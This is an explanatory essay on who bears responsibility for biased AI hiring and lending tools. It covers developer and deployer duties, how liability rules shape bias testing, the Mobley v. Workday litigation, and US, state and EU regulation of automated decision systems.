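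The mirror argument is right that no developer can undo centuries of inequality, but developers do choose the examples, the label, the measure of success and the uses they will sell a model for. In a trial, Optum and Obermeyer's team removed most of the health-care program's disparity by changing the label, without any change in society. Developers have much less control over stereotypes in web text, since removing a whole source may hardly change them. That is a good reason not to blame a developer for every stereotype its model has learned, but it doesn't justify selling the model for ranking job applicants without testing it.

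Profiting from a system is a reason to bear some of the cost when it harms people who gain nothing from it, though it doesn't prove wrongdoing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a dispute over a YouTube video, some commentators argued along these lines that Google should answer for damage caused by its profitable business. Others replied that a platform couldn't realistically approve every upload. The same reasoning applies to an employer that saves money by screening applicants with software, so both developer and deployer have a reason to contribute.

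### What deployers and developers each owe

There is a good case for holding the deployer mainly responsible. It decides whether to use a model, for which people and with what consequences. A developer can't anticipate every use, and a score that is harmless for suggesting training courses may be harmful for choosing whom to dismiss. The deployer also makes the final decision and could make a different one. Someone who has lost a job opportunity needs one organisation to complain to, and the employer that used the model is the only one she knows. Employers that can't escape responsibility by blaming their suppliers also have more reason to demand evidence from vendors before buying, and vendors will then demand it from developers.

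This last step assumes that deployers can get the evidence and understand it. A large bank might insist on seeing test results for each group, but a firm with twenty employees usually has to accept the vendor's terms. Cooper and colleagues note that some suppliers refuse independent audits, citing trade secrets.

Even a careful employer may have too few applicants to find a bias. If a tool recommends 50% of one group and 40% of another, an employer with 40 applicants from each group would measure that gap with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so it couldn't distinguish the gap from chance. A vendor that pooled 4,000 applicants from each group across its customers would have a margin of about 2 points. The vendor is therefore much better placed to find the bias, even though the employer knows more about the job.

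*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a compromise in which the organisation that uses the system keeps the primary responsibility, but developers and others in the chain take on duties according to how much they contributed to the risk, what they knew, what they controlled and what they could have prevented. For the applicant from Lagos, this means the developer should test how the model scores the same answer in different dialects. The vendor should monitor results across its customers and warn them of any gap. The employer should check that its cut-off suits the job and let rejected applicants ask for a person to read their answers. The annotators owe much less, since they followed instructions and may not have known what the ratings were for.

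*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) points out that the way a developer releases a model also affects who is responsible for it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can fix it for every customer at once and can stop a harmful use. A developer that has published the weights can do neither, so it has more reason to test the model beforehand, and anyone who modifies the model takes on more of the duty to test it again.

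Shared responsibility can recreate the problem of many hands if it remains vague. Schiff and colleagues therefore call for a concrete division of labour, and Cooper and colleagues suggest an audit at each stage instead of a single one at the end. Cooper and colleagues would also make whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pay for it, even without proof of fault. This last proposal concerns law as well as morality.

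The party that deserves the most blame can change as information moves along the chain. If the developer finds the dialect penalty and hides it, the employer has a good excuse but the developer doesn't. If the developer reports the penalty and the employer keeps rejecting people at 3.5, the employer becomes more blameworthy than the developer, who still has to repair the model.

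## How the law affects testing, disclosure and liability

A vendor with thousands of applicants on file is better placed than most employers to find bias in hiring software, but it may have a legal reason not to test for it. In a US lawsuit, each side can usually make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. A developer that audits its product may therefore be producing evidence for people who later sue it.

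### What an audit can prove in court

Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 20% chance that its tool is biased, and that losing a lawsuit over it would cost $50 million. If the tool is biased, applicants who sue have a 10% chance of winning using only outside evidence, and a 60% chance if they have the vendor's own audit.

expected cost without an audit = 0.2 × 0.1 × $50 million = $1 million

expected cost with an audit that applicants can obtain = 0.2 × 0.6 × $50 million = $6 million

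The audit adds $5 million to the expected cost of past decisions, not counting what the vendor spends on the test or a repair. It may still be worthwhile, because fixing a bias avoids later claims, but that saving is harder to estimate.

In US law, a claim of intentional discrimination requires proof of intent, and awareness of a harmful effect is not enough. A disparate impact claim doesn't require knowledge at all, so ignorance is no defence. Companies' common worry that an audit will prove they knew about a bias is therefore partly misplaced. The damaging part of an audit is the measurement. A disparate impact claimant has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that the practice caused it, and a good audit may provide much of this evidence. An employer can answer that the practice is necessary for the job, but it can still lose if it refused an equally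 good and less discriminatory alternative. An audit that compared several versions of a model may have found such an alternative.

Some other claims depend more on what the company knew, as moral blame does. In California, for example, a company is liable for aiding an employer's discrimination only if it knew the employer was breaking the law.

Acting on an audit also carries a legal risk. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. But the court left employers free to consider, before anyone sits a test, how to make it fair to every group. The ruling therefore makes it safer for a software vendor to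 test and repair a model before release than to withdraw scores that customers have already used.

### Missing data on race and disability

An auditor who wants to compare groups has to know who belongs to them, but the law can restrict collecting or using that information. US disability law generally forbids employers to ask about a disability before making a job offer. US lenders generally may not ask about race or sex on applications for non-mortgage loans. In the European Union, data protection law places special restrictions on the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not on data on sex or age. A European developer can therefore test for bias against women more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority.

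These rules exist because people have used such data to discriminate, and applicants may reasonably not want to give it to a company that is about to judge them. Auditors sometimes estimate race from names and addresses instead, but mistakes in the estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of group A and 40% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the auditor assigns 80% of people to the right one. If the mistakes are random, the measured rates are:

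people assigned to A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%

people assigned to B: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%

The gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 6. An auditor who knows how often the estimates are wrong can correct for this, but can infer almost nothing about disability from names.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor as agent

The leading American case on a vendor's liability began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and met the requirements, but got none of the jobs. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He alleges that Workday's tools rely on biased training data and discriminate by race, age and disability.

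US laws on job discrimination cover employers, their agents and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, but he filed a more detailed one. She then accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She reasoned that a company becomes an employer's agent when it takes over one of the employer's traditional tasks, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses people or software. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

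Lin gave the example of a spreadsheet to show where this liability stops. If an employer sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of an email service that delivers the rejections. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommend some applicants and reject others.

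At the hearing, Lin had also asked about a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that unaware employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. This is an example of the problem of many hands, and she concluded that Congress had dealt with it by including agents in the definition of an employer.

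Judge Lin let the disparate impact claims go ahead because of the number and timing of the rejections and the allegations about training data. She also noted that the complaint cited research on biased models and Amazon's abandoned hiring tool. At this stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that Workday's software is biased. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but Mobley can ask to restore them if discovery produces evidence of intent.

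In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim if they were 40 or over and had applied through Workday since September 2020. She reasoned that the main question, whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants, has the same answer for all of them, even though employers give its results different weight (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The standard of proof was low because the order's only immediate effect was to notify people. Workday warned that there could be hundreds of millions of people to notify. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that, by Workday's own figures, employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system during the period, including applications that no AI feature had assessed.

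In July 2025 Lin extended the group to people assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired the year before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

### Private tests and customers' records

Mobley's lawyers also tried to obtain Workday's bias tests. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the tests' data, code and results were protected by attorney–client privilege, which keeps communications between clients and their lawyers confidential when they are made for legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she relied mainly on Workday's statements that its lawyers had chosen the data, that the tests were for legal advice rather than a business purpose, and that no regulator had received the data.

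The plaintiffs had objected that testing code is engineers' work. Beeler accepted that raw data is not privileged, but held that a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers. The firm recommends Workday's arrangement as a model for other companies. It also warns that a company could lose the protection by using favourable results to defend itself in court, and that routine compliance tests may not be protected at all.

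Legal privilege gives companies an incentive to put lawyers in charge of tests that engineers need to repair the product. Workday restricted access to its tests and their results to people who needed them to give legal advice. Companies can still repair a product whose tests are privileged, but those that want to keep the results secret have a reason to tell fewer of their own staff about them.

The ruling also lets a company advertise tests that nobody outside it can check. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday said it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,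 records that a year earlier, when the plaintiffs requested the group membership data behind Workday's bias evaluations, the company replied that "no such data exists". The two statements may be compatible, since Workday could, for instance, have estimated people's groups or used invented applications. Without seeing the tests, outsiders can't tell how it measured harm to a group.

The plaintiffs also did not get real applicants' records from Workday. Under Workday's contracts, customers own their data, so Beeler found that the company had no legal right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. However, Beeler ordered Workday to produce its federal reports on its workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff and the reports could be relevant to what it knew about disparities.

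CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that if they fail to keep the records needed to check for a disparity, a court or regulator may infer one. It advises them to negotiate a right to their applicants' scores and the vendor's test results before signing a contract.

### Workday's defence

In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California's anti-discrimination law go ahead. Workday had argued that the law doesn't protect people outside California who apply for jobs outside the state. Lin replied that the company allegedly designs its tools and screens applicants from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday would be liable under this law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable for theirs. Lin also let stand a claim that the tools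 reject disabled people by using proxies such as medical leave.

Workday denies all the claims, saying that its tools look only at qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age group, a collective that more than 15,000 people had opted into. It also asked Lin to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which would normally include everyone who fits their descriptions without requiring them to opt in. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says that for most people in the age group, there is no evidence that any of these features assessed them.

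Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to treat a long run of rejections as proof of a biased algorithm. But it doesn't show that the features are fair, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Testing their fairness would require comparing selection rates by age with the features on and off. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained did not include it.

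Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, people may have to sue one at a time, and few could afford the statistical evidence. If the plaintiffs win, they will still have to prove their case. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### The federal retreat and the states

Private lawsuits like Mobley's matter more now that the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, told its staff to close its disparate impact investigations. One of these began with a complaint from Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who said that delivery quotas hurt women more than men by leaving too little time for toilet breaks. She sued the commission, but Maatman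 and colleagues report that a judge dismissed her case in November 2025 and suggested that she could sue Amazon instead. Disparate impact in hiring is still illegal, because the orders changed only how the statute is enforced.

A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerns a different kind of bias. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites as an example of bias a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Gemini made this kind of error in 2024. The order doesn't change the law on hiring or lending, but it gives developers that sell to the government a reason to be wary of bias corrections that might look political.

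In 2024, Colorado passed the broadest state law, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). People who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

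California and Illinois have kept broader protection. Californian regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant in a dispute, as are the quality and recency of the test and the employer's response to the result. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates in effect, even unintentionally, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers there must also tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions, but the law doesn't require a bias audit.

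Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has, since October 2026, barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. As of June 2026, neither Congress nor a court had overridden any of these laws, according to GLACIS (2026), a vendor that tracks them.

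### New York City's audit law

New York City has required some employers to publish bias audits since July 2023. Before an employer uses an automated tool to choose among applicants, an independent auditor must have tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

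The employer publishes a summary and tells applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool that selects one group half as often as another. However, the published figure could help someone sue under other laws. The law doesn't require tests for age or disability.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because many may not have used a tool that the law covers. New York City counts a tool only if its output is the sole basis for the decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or can override the other factors. An employer can decide for itself that its tool falls outside this definition because its recruiters also rely on other factors, and outsiders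 can't check. The researchers call a missing report "null compliance" because it could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply.

Employers with embarrassing audit results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools, so the published audits are probably not a representative sample. The fines are also small, at up to $1,500 per violation, though they can accumulate daily.

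Enforcement has depended mainly on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software assessed them are unlikely to complain. New York State's comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that New York City had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had found one problem among the 32 companies they reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

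### The European Union's duties and delays

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include most of those used for recruitment, credit scoring and education. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

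Representative data can still have biased labels. Article 10 also addresses that problem by requiring developers to state what they assume the data measures. A developer that used health costs to represent illness would have to write that assumption down, which would at least give someone a chance to question it.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, also makes an exception to the limits on sensitive data. A developer of a high-risk system may use data on ethnic origin or health to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. It has to restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why it was needed. Nobody has to supply such data, so a developer still needs applicants who are willing to state their ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending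 the exception to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category.

Developers don't yet have to meet the EU's duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, European applicants have to rely mainly on older equality and data protection laws. Under the equality laws, an applicant who shows facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to see whom the employer had hired, but that the employer's refusal to give her any information could count towards shifting that burden.

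The new Product Liability Directive makes companies liable, without proof of fault, for harm from defects in software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. A woman might therefore have a claim if she was injured because a biased program missed her heart attack, but not if the program rejected her for a job. A separate proposal on AI liability would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

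### Rules that reward testing and rules that punish it

| Rule | If a company tests | If it doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney–client privilege (US) | It can keep tests for legal advice secret | No direct penalty |
| Self-test privilege for lenders (US) | It can keep some results secret if it corrects likely violations | No direct penalty |
| California's hiring rules | A good test and a prompt response can help its defence | The lack of a test can count against it |
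| New York City's audit law | It has to publish the results, good or bad | A fine, if the city finds out |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | It has to document the results for regulators | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The vendor in the earlier example faced an extra $5 million in expected costs because an audit would raise applicants' chance of winning from 10% to 60%. Keeping the audit secret would remove that cost by leaving the chance at 10%. This would encourage the vendor to test, but it would not help applicants the tool has already rejected. A court could instead treat the lack of an audit as evidence of bias. If that also raised applicants' chance of winning to 60%, the vendor would save nothing by skipping the audit. Companies might then commission weak tests just to have something to show. California's rules guard against this by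 making the quality of the test relevant, though judges will need expert help to assess it.

American law lets a lender keep a voluntary test of its own compliance private, but only if the lender acts to correct any likely violation the test finds. This privilege covers tests that create new information, such as sending matched pairs of pretend customers to a branch. It doesn't cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, so it would not protect most audits of a lending model. Extending it to those audits would give lenders more reason to carry them out, but would also deprive borrowers of some of the best evidence of past harm.

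Colorado's 2024 law offered AI companies a similar bargain. A company that found a violation through its own testing, corrected it, and followed a recognised framework such as NIST's would have had a defence against the attorney general. The state repealed the law before anyone could use the defence, so there is no evidence of whether it would have led to more testing.

The EU's approach will give companies less choice about testing. Developers of high-risk systems will have to include test reports and measures of possible discriminatory effects in their technical documentation, which regulators can demand to see. This removes the advantage of not testing for discrimination, provided that regulators check. The rules don't give rejected applicants the results, so they may still need a court order or a regulator's help to get them.
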